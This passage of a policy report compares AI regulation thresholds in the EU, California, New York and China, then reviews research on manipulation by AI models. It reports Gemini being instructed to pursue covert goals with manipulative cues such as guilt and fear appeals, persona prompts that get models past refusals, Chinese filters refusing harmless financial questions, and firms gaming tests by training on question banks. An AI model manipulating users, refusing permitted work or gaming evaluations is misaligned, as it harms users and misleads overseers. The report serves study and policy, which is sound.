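The presumption works against the provider, like a prima facie speed limit in Texas, but the provider can rebut it by arguing, with evidence such as test scores, that its model is, as an exception, not among the most advanced. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made a powerful model safe, because the duties already require providers to reduce the risk. Since the comparison is with the best models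 of the day, a provider should find it easier to exempt a new model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 2027 than in 2025. The Commission can also designate a model below the line as posing systemic risk, based on its test results or number of users, for example.

Providers of models above the line do not yet have a safe harbor for showing that they comply. The Commission points them to a voluntary code of practice, but only official technical standards would create a presumption of conformity. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission has not yet requested any such standards for general-purpose models.

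California's SB 53 covers developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The count includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year are "large frontier developers" and have heavier duties.

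New York's RAISE Act originally used a test based on how much a developer had spent on computation. An amendment replaced this with California's tests, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Under the amended act, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its model. The act does not cover companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with New York's and California's laws because all three center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

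| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
| Way out for a model above the line | Rebut the presumption | None | None |
| Way to cover a model below it | Designation by the Commission | None | None |
| Revenue test for heavier duties | None | Above $500 million | Above $500 million |
| Start | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

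### Counting the operations

For some large language models, the Commission's guidelines accept a simple estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training computation, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments that make up the training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to run the model and about four more to work out how to adjust it. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs

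6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a tenth below the EU line and less than a tenth of the American one. Using 12 percent more parameters or tokens would put the model over the EU line.

A developer can instead calculate training computation by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they actually reach. If 5,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second run at 40 percent of that speed, they perform 9 × 10^24 FLOP in 52 days. They cross the EU line six days later, though the model will hardly be more dangerous by then.

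The Commission allows any method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30 percent. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may therefore have used 1.17 × 10^25. The formula is meant for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. A model with 400 billion parameters that uses 50 billion at a time would need 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train on the same text, half as much as the smaller model above.

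### Why lawmakers chose computation

California's governor asked a group of academics for advice after vetoing an earlier AI bill. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) compares possible thresholds by when a developer learns whether it is covered, how easily it can measure the quantity and whether outsiders can check it. Training computation does well on the first two. A developer has to reserve chips before a large training run, so it can tell in advance whether it will cross the threshold and prepare for the duties. It learns test results only after training, and user numbers only after release. Computation is also easy to measure, because a developer can estimate it in minutes.

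The compute threshold also excludes small organizations from regulation, so they don't need a separate exemption. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that a 10^26 FLOP training run costs around $100 million, far more than most universities can afford.

It is less certain that outsiders can check how much computation a developer used. A large training run is hard to hide, because it needs a data center and a lot of electricity, and cloud companies already record chip use for billing. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that regulators have relied on developers' own figures and have had no independent technical means of verifying them. Nobody can count the operations used to train a model by examining the finished product, whereas a laboratory can measure the lead in a protein powder bought from a shop.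 The figure is therefore hard to fake only if the regulator can see the data center's records.

### Better methods and an aging number

Training computation is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for danger. With fixed methods, models improve predictably as training computation grows, but methods keep improving. If better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given capability every year, a developer three years from now could use 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP to match a model trained today with 10^25 FLOP.

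At the same time, developers train ever larger models. Ansari cites an estimate that training computation at the frontier has doubled about every six months, a tenfold increase in 20 months. A fixed line therefore covers a growing number of models that are no longer exceptional, which makes it too strict. It also becomes too lenient, because smaller models as capable as the ones it was meant for stay below it.

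The EU's line reflects the technology of 2023. According to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026), tens of models were expected to pass it soon. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the number, and as of April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, although a review was among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). One proposal, which Ansari cites, would raise the line to 10^26. This would exempt ordinary models from the duties, but also any unusually efficient ones between the current line and the new one.

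### Four loopholes and their repairs

Pistillo and Villalobos examine four techniques that could keep a capable model below a training-compute threshold. When they wrote, a federal executive order, since revoked, set the main American threshold. Later EU guidelines address some of the gaps.

| Technique | Estimated effect | Proposed repair | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning: training a finished model further | About 15% more computation gives a measurable gain | Count fine-tuning above 15% of the original training | Count it |
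| Distillation: training a model on a larger one's output | Up to about 10 times less computation | Cover any model whose teacher is above the line, or lower the line tenfold | Leave out the teacher's training |
| Expansion: adding parameters to a trained model | 20% to 76% less computation | Lower the EU line to between 2 and 5 × 10^24 | Count the original training but make no allowance for the saving |
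| More computation per request | 100 to 1,000 times more per request replaces about 99% of training | Convert the excess into training computation | Do not count it |

The 15 percent figure comes from a published scaling law, in which a model's prediction error is proportional to C^(−0.15), where C is the training computation. The error varies by about 1 percent between similar training runs, so Pistillo and Villalobos treat a 2 percent fall as the smallest reliable improvement. A 2 percent fall requires (1/0.98)^(1/0.15) = 1.144 times the computation, or 14.4 percent more. By this measure, the EU's 30 percent tolerance for estimates is about twice the smallest increase in computation that reliably improves a model.

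However, a model can improve greatly at particular skills without much change in its average error. Pistillo and Villalobos mention a fine-tuning method that greatly improved some results with 0.1 to 1 percent of the original computation. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well, poses the same problem. California counts these operations like any others, but a FLOP spent practicing finding software flaws may improve that skill far more than a FLOP spent training on general text.

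Distillation is probably the most serious loophole, because it saves a lot of computation and developers already use it to make models cheaper to run. A developer could train a "teacher" model above the line, use it to train a smaller "student", and release only the student. New York's original act addressed this by covering models distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amendment removed that clause.

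The EU guidelines count toward a student model's total the operations a teacher model performs to generate training text that is not public, including text the developer discards, but not the teacher's own training. Suppose a teacher with a trillion parameters took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Generating a trillion tokens for a student takes it about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Training the student, which has 20 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens takes another 1.8 × 10^24. The student's total under the guidelines is 3.8 × 10^24, well below the EU line. The result is less certain if one company makes both models, because the guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large training run as a single model, and the Commission might argue that this includes the student.

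Extra computation when a model is in use is the hardest to bring under a threshold. A company can have a model write a thousand answers and select the best, which can match a model with far more training. Under Pistillo and Villalobos's proposal, a 10^24 FLOP model that uses a thousand times the normal computation per request would count as a 10^26 FLOP model. They doubt that many developers would avoid regulation this way, since every request becomes much more expensive. The expense is less of a deterrent for a single dangerous task, where one good answer may be enough, than for a mass-market chatbot. The developer may also not know before release how much computation customers will use, whereas knowing the figure in advance is one of the main advantages of counting training computation.

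A further drawback of every adjustment for savings is that it replaces a count of computation with an estimate of how much the developer would otherwise have needed. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the current estimates come from experiments that other researchers designed for different purposes.

### Models that another company modifies

Companies often fine-tune a model that someone else has trained. The Commission generally treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if its modification used more than a third of the original model's training computation. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. A company that does count as a provider under this rule only has to document its modification.

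The Commission chose a proportion because the same amount of extra data takes more computation on a larger model. For very large models, this allows a lot of unregulated training. If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, another company could add 9 × 10^24, as much as the entire training of the 100-billion-parameter model above, without becoming a provider. The original developer would still have duties for its own model. But the Commission says that a developer cannot reasonably foresee the effects of changes above a third, and the effects of a 30 percent change are not much easier to predict.

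A different gap arises just below 10^25 FLOP. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and an unrelated company adds 2 × 10^24. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 is above the line, but the first company stayed below it and the second added less than a third of the original amount. On the numbers alone, neither has to notify the Commission. A developer could not create this gap by hiring a contractor, since work done on its behalf counts as its own. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still act if the change made the model significantly more capable.

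### Have developers stayed below a line on purpose?

There is no well-established case of a developer limiting a training run or splitting a company to avoid one of these thresholds, and the scenarios in Pistillo and Villalobos are hypothetical. The concern is therefore based on incentives and on what firms did in other fields.

The incentives differ between developers, as they did between the van fleets. A company planning a 10^27 FLOP model would have to cut its training computation by 99 percent to get below the EU line, so it will accept the duties. One planning 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would have to cut only a sixth, which by the scaling law above would raise its model's prediction error by about 3 percent. Developers just behind the leaders are therefore the most likely to avoid the line deliberately.

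The lack of known cases is weak evidence that no developer deliberately keeps models below the line. Economists could detect bunching at 43 percent because they had records of more than a million mortgages. At the end of 2024, only about 20 models appeared to exceed 10^25 FLOP, and many developers do not publish the figures needed to tell whether their models exceed it. The laws are also new. Even a cluster of models just below the line would be hard to interpret, since a developer may choose a smaller or distilled model because it costs less to run.

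### Revenue, capability and users

Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to base a threshold on whatever the law is meant to address, and they warn against using computation alone.

| Basis for the line | When the developer knows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Before training | Misses better methods and later use |
| Cost of training | Before training, if prices are stable | Changes with the price of chips |
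| Revenue | After the financial year | Misses small companies with powerful models |
| Test results | After training | Few agreed tests |
| Number of users | After release | Comes late, and is hard to count for models anyone can download |

A revenue test protects start-ups, but revenue has little to do with what a model can do. Bommasani and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with an influential model, and generally advise against thresholds based on company size. California and New York use revenue only to impose heavier duties on developers already above 10^26 FLOP, so the revenue test doesn't affect a supermarket chain with no frontier model. But a laboratory with $2 billion from investors and no sales could train a frontier model and face only the lighter duties. If it then earned $1 billion in its first year of sales, the heavier duties would begin the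 following year.

Counting affiliates' revenue prevents a company from avoiding the test by putting its laboratory and its sales business in separate firms. The risk from small developers remains. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and require further legislation.

Under a dollar threshold such as New York's original $100 million, whether the law covers a training run depends partly on the price of computation. If that price halves, a run that cost $120 million costs $60 million and is no longer covered, though it produces the same model.

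Test results come closest to measuring the danger itself. A law on cyberattacks, for example, could cover models that find software vulnerabilities above a certain rate. But developers would get the results too late to know whether they had duties during training. A developer that wanted to stay below the threshold would also have a reason to test its model halfheartedly, much as banks with too little capital underreported their risk. Bommasani and colleagues consider such thresholds promising but say it is unclear which tests are trustworthy enough.

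They conclude that computation may work best as an easy-to-apply first filter, with closer scrutiny for the models it selects. The EU's system comes close to this, since evidence about a model's capability can change the outcome after the model crosses 10^25 FLOP. The filter works better for models above the line, because their providers must notify the Commission. The developer of a highly capable model below the line has no such duty, so the Commission has to discover the model itself or wait for an alert from its scientific panel.

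## China's pass rates for generative AI services

China expects a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public to show that at least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers are acceptable. This tests how the model answers questions, which cannot be predicted from the amount of computation used to train it. The test is the closest thing to a numerical safe harbor for AI output, although passing it gives no legal protection.

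The figure comes from TC260-003, which China's cybersecurity standards committee released in February 2024. The government turned it into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has translated both, as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) and *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

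### Approval without protection

China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values", a standard as vague as any in American law. Services that could shape public opinion or mobilize people must also pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In practice, this covers most public chatbots and image generators. By the end of October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the filing, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications had completed a simpler local registration, which is enough for a product that only calls a model already on file.

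The standard is recommended rather than mandatory, as the letters GB/T indicate, but its introduction says that it supports filing. Under TC260-003, a company can assess itself or hire an outside firm, and at least three senior people must sign a self-assessment. Missing a requirement, including a numerical one, does not formally end the application, because the company can report the miss if it explains why and describes either an equally effective measure or a plan to comply.

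Meeting every numerical requirement does not guarantee approval. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process in 2024. Companies gave the authorities test accounts, and some had to retune their models several times before the CAC was satisfied. Scholars disagree on whether this is a registration or a license, but it is in effect a license, because the CAC can keep a product offline until it accepts the model's answers.

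A company can also be penalized after its service is approved. Pan and Xu (2026) note in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that the CAC can fine companies or shut them down, and that in a 2025 campaign it had firms strengthen their filters for political and pornographic content. The pass rates only make approval easier, and nothing in either document protects a company whose model scored 95 percent and then gave a forbidden answer.

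### The numbers

Both documents use the same pass marks.

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | At most 5% refused |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
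| Training data, checked by software | 10% of all the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Each source of training data | A random sample, size not set | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |

The national standard puts only the 90 percent mark and the 5 percent limit on data sources in its main text. The other figures are in an appendix of reference methods.

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. Eight come under socialist core values, and include terrorism, pornography and false information as well as subversion and separatism. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

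The software check on training data is partly circular because companies may use the same keyword lists and classifiers to filter the data and to check what is left. A list that misses a forbidden phrase during filtering will miss it again during the check, so a poor list can produce a high score. The human check of 4,000 items is therefore the main safeguard.

### Why refusals have a floor and a ceiling

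A refusal contains none of the 31 risks, so a model that declined every question would score 100 percent on both the first test and the forbidden questions. It would still fail, because a model may refuse no more than 5 percent of permitted questions. A model that answered everything would fail the requirement to refuse at least 95 percent of forbidden ones.

Together the two limits require a model to distinguish the two kinds of question. Suppose a filter gives each question a sensitivity score and refuses those above a cutoff. If the scores in each bank follow a normal curve of the same width, the model can meet both limits only if the banks' average scores are at least about 3.3 standard deviations apart. If the averages are closer than that, no cutoff meets both limits, because raising it to reduce wrong refusals also lets the model answer more questions it should refuse.

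The questions that a model should answer must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender and health, but each topic needs only 20 questions. In a bank of 500, a filter that blocked every question about ethnicity could refuse only 4 percent and pass, while one that blocked two such topics would refuse 8 percent and fail. The company also writes both banks and can leave out borderline questions, so a model that refuses all such questions can pass both tests while being much less useful than its score suggests.

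### A model just below the mark

Suppose a model gives acceptable answers to 89 percent of the risky questions users might ask, and the company tests it on 1,000 of them chosen at random. On average, it would answer 890 acceptably, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.89 × 0.11), or about 10. To pass, it needs 900, which is about one standard deviation above the average.

| True share of acceptable answers | Chance of at least 900 out of 1,000 |
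|---|---|
| 88% | 3% |
| 89% | 17% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 91% | 88% |
| 92% | 99% |

The standard calls for both a human and an automated check of the answers. If each uses its own sample and judges correctly, the 89 percent model has about a 3 percent chance of passing both. However, neither document limits the number of attempts. A company that assessed itself 20 times with fresh samples would have a 44 percent chance of passing both checks in at least one assessment.

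With 1,000 questions, luck matters less than it does in the banks' backtest, where failures are rare. The choice of questions matters more. The question bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 on each of the other 14 risks. These minimums account for 1,130 of the 2,000 questions, and the company can distribute the remaining 870 as it likes. If its model gives acceptable answers to 85 percent of questions on the first 17 risks and 95 percent on the other 14, it scores 90.8 percent on the whole bank when all 870 go to the other 14 and 86.4 percent when they all go to the first 17.

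### How firms prepare

The national standard suggests that companies build a bank of questions likely to provoke bad answers, use it to improve the model, and test again. The standard does not require companies to keep these questions separate from those in the official test. Suppose a model handles 84 percent of unfamiliar questions acceptably. If the company trains it on half the test bank and it then handles 98 percent of that half acceptably, its score on the whole bank is 91 percent, but it is no better with unfamiliar questions. The company is supposed to update the bank every month, which helps only if the new questions are really different from the old ones.

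The regulator's own tests are harder to prepare for because it does not publish them. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes a Financial Times report in which an employee of a Hangzhou AI company described an audit by a CAC team at its office. The company first failed for unclear reasons and asked its peers for advice. "It takes a bit of guessing and adjusting", the employee said.

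Specialized agencies now sell AI companies help preparing for the tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*. A 2025 market study by the Chinese consultancy 数世咨询 found that compliance was the main reason companies bought products to protect their models. Companies can also practice easily with public question sets. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) describes one with 3,100 questions based on the 31 risks.

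Companies also put filters around the model. Under the standard, these cannot raise the score for acceptable answers, because it defines model-generated content as unprocessed output. But users see the filtered service, and a regulator with a test account presumably does too. *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule* (Woo, 2025) reports that much of the censorship disappeared when American researchers ran Chinese models on their own computers. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that restrictions in DeepSeek's R1 persist across languages and pass to models distilled from it, which suggests that some of the censorship comes from training rather than filters.

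Filters can block harmless questions. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), eight models from Chinese providers refused 18 of 23,736 attempts at purely financial questions, or 0.08 percent, while other models refused none. Kimi K2.6, when tested through its native route, refused 20 times, including on six questions about Nintendo, whose annual report contained nothing political. The 0.08 percent rate is far below the 5 percent ceiling, so the standard gives companies little reason to fix such errors.

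Whether a filter counts as real compliance depends on how people access the model. Blocking a harmful answer is as good as training the model not to give it when people use the company's chatbot, but the filter does not reduce harm when they download the model and run it without the filter.

### Political control or protection from harm?

The minimum question counts give political content more weight than many personal harms. Subversion, separatism and damage to the national image each fall under a risk that requires at least 50 questions. The list does not name fraud or self-harm. Self-harm presumably falls under danger to someone's physical or mental health, which requires only 20 questions, or 1 percent of the smallest permitted bank. A model could fail all 20 and still score 99 percent. The test of forbidden questions only has to cover the first two groups of risks, so it might not include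 self-harm.

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent, DeepSeek 36 percent and Ernie Bot 32 percent, while the models from outside China refused between 0 and 2.8 percent. The gap was much smaller on less sensitive topics. A version of ChatGLM that predates the Interim Measures refused only 10 percent. This is consistent with regulation having caused the refusals, but Pan and Xu caution that their comparison cannot establish that.

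In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared requests that differed only in the country they concerned. Chinese models refused substantially more often when the request concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or fictional place. They were also more likely to refuse help with organizing people than with expressing an opinion, even when the aim was a peaceful rally in support of the government. A general concern for users' safety would not explain either pattern.

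There is also some evidence of wider benefits. Woo reports that researchers outside China who reviewed both countries' chatbots found the Chinese ones often safer by some measures, with less violence and pornography and less tendency to steer people toward self-harm. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Woo that political content has always been the Party's top priority but that some officials care deeply about other effects, especially on children. The standard calls for parental controls and safeguards in psychological counseling but sets no pass marks for them. China has separate rules for companion chatbots.

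It is doubtful how much of this benefit comes from the tests. Cui, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations*, put 2,303 questions in Chinese to 20 models. Most of the questions came from a set by Fudan University and the China Electronics Standardization Institute, both of which helped draft the standard. Five of the 11 foreign models met the compliance threshold, and Claude 4.5 scored 98.3 percent, slightly above the best Chinese result the researchers list. The Chinese models' lead was largest on ideology and small on commercial violations. Outside politics, ordinary safety training evidently achieves much of what the test measures. Some models also scored well by refusing ambiguous questions, which the ceiling on refusals should discourage.

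A model that scores well on plain questions may still give unsafe answers when a determined user tries to trick it. Sheehan said that Chinese chatbots questioned in English can be easier to trick into giving dangerous information than American ones. Cui and colleagues found the opposite in Chinese. When they gave models a dangerous persona and told them not to refuse, average compliance fell from 97 to 91 percent among Chinese models and from 89 to 61 percent among foreign ones. Both findings can be true because they concern different languages and probably different kinds of content. The standard requires test questions in every language a service supports, but sets no separate pass mark for attempts to get around the safeguards.

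No pass rate covers the most severe harms. TC260-003 told companies to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it set no test for these risks, and the national standard leaves the passage out.

The evidence that the system enforces political rules is much stronger than the evidence that it reduces fraud or self-harm, partly because the government publishes only the successful filings. It does not release scores, failed attempts or its own test questions, and CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) says it is unclear how closely companies follow the standards. Authorities reported removing 960,000 pieces of illegal or harmful AI content during a three-month campaign, but that total does not show how much came from services that had passed. With the scores of all 1,245 services, economists could look for bunching just above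 90 percent, as they did at the mortgage limit. They would also need records of harm from before and after each service was approved to learn whether the tests protect users.

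## Manipulation by AI models: what has been measured

Manipulation involves both a model's answers and their effect on the people who read them, but China's tests check only the answers. Researchers have begun to measure how often a model uses manipulative techniques (its propensity) and how much people's beliefs or actions change as a result (its efficacy). A safe harbor could set a numerical threshold for either measure.

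### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and nudging

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the most detailed study of both measures. It defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. Manipulation is the harmful kind of persuasion that works by getting around a person's ability to reason, and deception is a special case of manipulation. Nudging and coercion are related but separate.

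| Kind of influence | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Compares the fund's fees, risks and returns with those of a savings account |
| Nudging | Shows the fund as the preselected option |
| Manipulation | Hints that a loving parent would not leave the money in savings |
| Deception | Says the fund has never lost money, although it has |
| Coercion | Blocks withdrawals until the customer agrees |

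A chatbot that mentions only the fund's good years is harder to classify, because each statement is true but the customer gets a false impression of the fund.

### What the European ban requires

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits harmful manipulation, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under the European Commission's 2025 *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, an authority must establish four conditions and a causal link between them.

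| Element | What the authority must show | Where the line falls |
|---|---|---|
| Supply or use | A company put the AI system on the market, into service or to use | Research before release is exempt |
| Technique | The system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Nobody has to have intended it, since a system can learn such techniques in training |
| Distortion | The technique appreciably impaired people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decided differently | A likely effect is enough |
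| Significant harm | The decision caused serious physical, psychological or financial harm, or was reasonably likely to | Bruises or temporary discomfort are too minor |
| Causal link | The technique plausibly led to the decision, and the decision to the harm | Causes that the company could not foresee or control do not count |

One of the Commission's examples is a wellness chatbot that exploits users' weaknesses to push them into extreme exercise without rest or water. The ban applies if some users could reasonably be expected to follow the advice and suffer heart attacks, and if the company took no suitable precautions, even though it meant to improve their health.

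Authorities normally judge distortion by the effect on an average member of the affected group, a test borrowed from consumer law. The European Commission notes that this "is not a statistical test", so nobody has to prove that a certain percentage of people changed their decision. Trial data can inform the judgment, but no number is enough to decide it.

The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI contains no safe harbor. The Commission encourages companies to be transparent, give users control and follow industry standards. These steps would help a company defend itself, but they don't create a presumption that it complied. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the threshold for a violation is high and partly subjective. Boine (2025), in *Unveiling Hidden Assumptions*, argues that the ban misses many manipulative practices because it rests on mistaken beliefs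 about human rationality.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for the most advanced models comes closer to requiring a number. According to CSET, developers who sign the code must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Under the code's text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached, but each company chooses its own tiers. They must also leave a safety margin and may not release a model whose risk they judge unacceptable. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a meeting where signatories were still discussing how to identify harmful manipulation scenarios.

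### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

In March 2026 Akbulut and colleagues published results from nine experiments on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. They tested Google's own Gemini 3 Pro. Participants first gave an opinion on a scale of 0 to 100, for example by rating their support for police use of live facial recognition, dividing an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, or choosing between two sleep supplements.

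The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of three groups. The control group read cards with one-sided arguments. The other two groups chatted with the model for at least five exchanges. In the "non-explicit" group, the researchers gave the model a covert goal, such as promoting the risky fund, but told it not to deceive people or invent information. In the "explicit" group, they told it to pursue the goal using specific manipulative techniques.

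Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and made choices that seemed to have real consequences. They could donate part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group, put an extra $1 into their investment plan, or give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. At the end, the researchers explained that the campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious.

A belief "flipped" if the participant started on the other side of the scale's midpoint and crossed it. It "strengthened" if a participant who was neutral or already agreed moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end, for example from 60 to 80. The study reports effects as odds ratios. In finance, 153 participants who read the cards flipped and 282 did not, so the odds were 0.54. In the explicit group, 327 flipped and 175 did not, so the odds were 1.87. The odds ratio is therefore about 3.4. The percentages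 below come from the study's counts, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the cards.

| Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit | Explicit | Odds ratio, non-explicit | Odds ratio, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% | 1.83* | 2.10* |
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.39* | 1.46* |
| Policy: signed a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% | 1.25* | 1.34* |
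| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.05* | 3.44* |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% | 3.53* | 4.76* |
| Finance: asked to see an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.38* | 1.52* |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% | 0.79 | 1.42* |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% | 0.73* | 1.04 |
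| Health: asked to see an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% | 1.05 | 1.07 |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.02 | 1.16 |

The model changed beliefs more than it changed what people did with their money, and it had by far the most influence in finance. In health, the non-explicit model strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's built-in caution about medical topics made it dull to talk to, and participants rated it as more repetitive and less helpful there. The health cards were also unusually convincing, perhaps because they looked like reviews by other users. Since the model's effect is measured against the cards, more convincing cards make that effect smaller.

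### More manipulation, similar results

To measure propensity, the researchers had another language model check every reply in the policy experiments for eight manipulative cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, maligning other groups, casting doubt on the user's surroundings, and casting doubt on the user's perception. At least one cue appeared in 30.3 percent of replies in the explicit group and 8.8 percent in the non-explicit group, but the two groups did not differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes.

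Participants were less likely to move toward the model's view when it appealed to fear or guilt, so those cues may have backfired. They were more likely to do so when it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources. These are only correlations, and the model may, for instance, have appealed to guilt mainly with people who were already resisting. The researchers also did not correct for the number of comparisons.

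This is the study's most important finding for regulation, because a regulator who capped propensity could not assume that influence would fall. Propensity would be the more convenient number for a safe harbor, since developers can measure it before release without exposing anyone to the model. The evidence is narrow, though, because the researchers counted cues only in the policy experiments. In health, explicit instructions to manipulate did significantly increase both flipped and strengthened beliefs compared with the non-explicit version, and in finance they increased strengthened beliefs.

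Results from one country may not apply to another. Results in India differed significantly from those in the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the British and American results differed from each other in 5 of 12. For example, Indian participants were more willing to commit money in policy and health, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. But these comparisons pool all the experimental groups, so the differences may partly reflect how people in each country respond to any message or offer.

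The study also did not test a model that was simply trying to help, which is the case that most concerns an ordinary developer. Both versions of the model had a covert goal. The experiments also could not test for significant harm, because causing it would be unethical. For the purposes of Article 5, a trial like this can provide good evidence about technique, changed decisions and the link between them, but whether those decisions lead to significant harm remains a matter of judgment.

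### Benchmarks, simulated users and persuasion trials

A benchmark is cheaper than a trial because it needs no participants. DarkBench, which Akbulut and colleagues review, checks single answers for manipulative design patterns such as flattery and tactics to keep users talking. It can compare models quickly, but benchmarks of this kind cannot measure efficacy because they don't test the answers on people.

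Simulated users allow longer conversations. Akbulut and colleagues had a language model play people with different levels of knowledge and resistance. Manipulative cues appeared in 64.5 percent of replies in the explicit condition and 22.3 percent in the non-explicit condition, both more than double the rates in real conversations. When the model's only instruction was to help the simulated user decide, the rate was 1.9 percent. The explicit condition had the higher rate with both real and simulated users, so simulation may be good enough for comparing versions of a model. It is less suited to testing against a fixed cap, because a model could pass with real users and fail with simulated ones.

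The largest persuasion experiments directly measure how much AI models change people's opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with 19 language models, which were almost always instructed to persuade them. On average across conditions, opinions moved 9.4 points on a 100-point scale compared with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. A month after one set of conversations, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained.

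The researchers randomly varied the model's strategy. Telling it to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Moral appeals tailored to the listener's values did worse than the plain instruction. Tailoring the conversation to personal information added only 0.4 points. Across strategies, each additional factual claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The strength of that correlation is very uncertain, but models also tended to make more claims when other changes, such as extra training, made them more persuasive.

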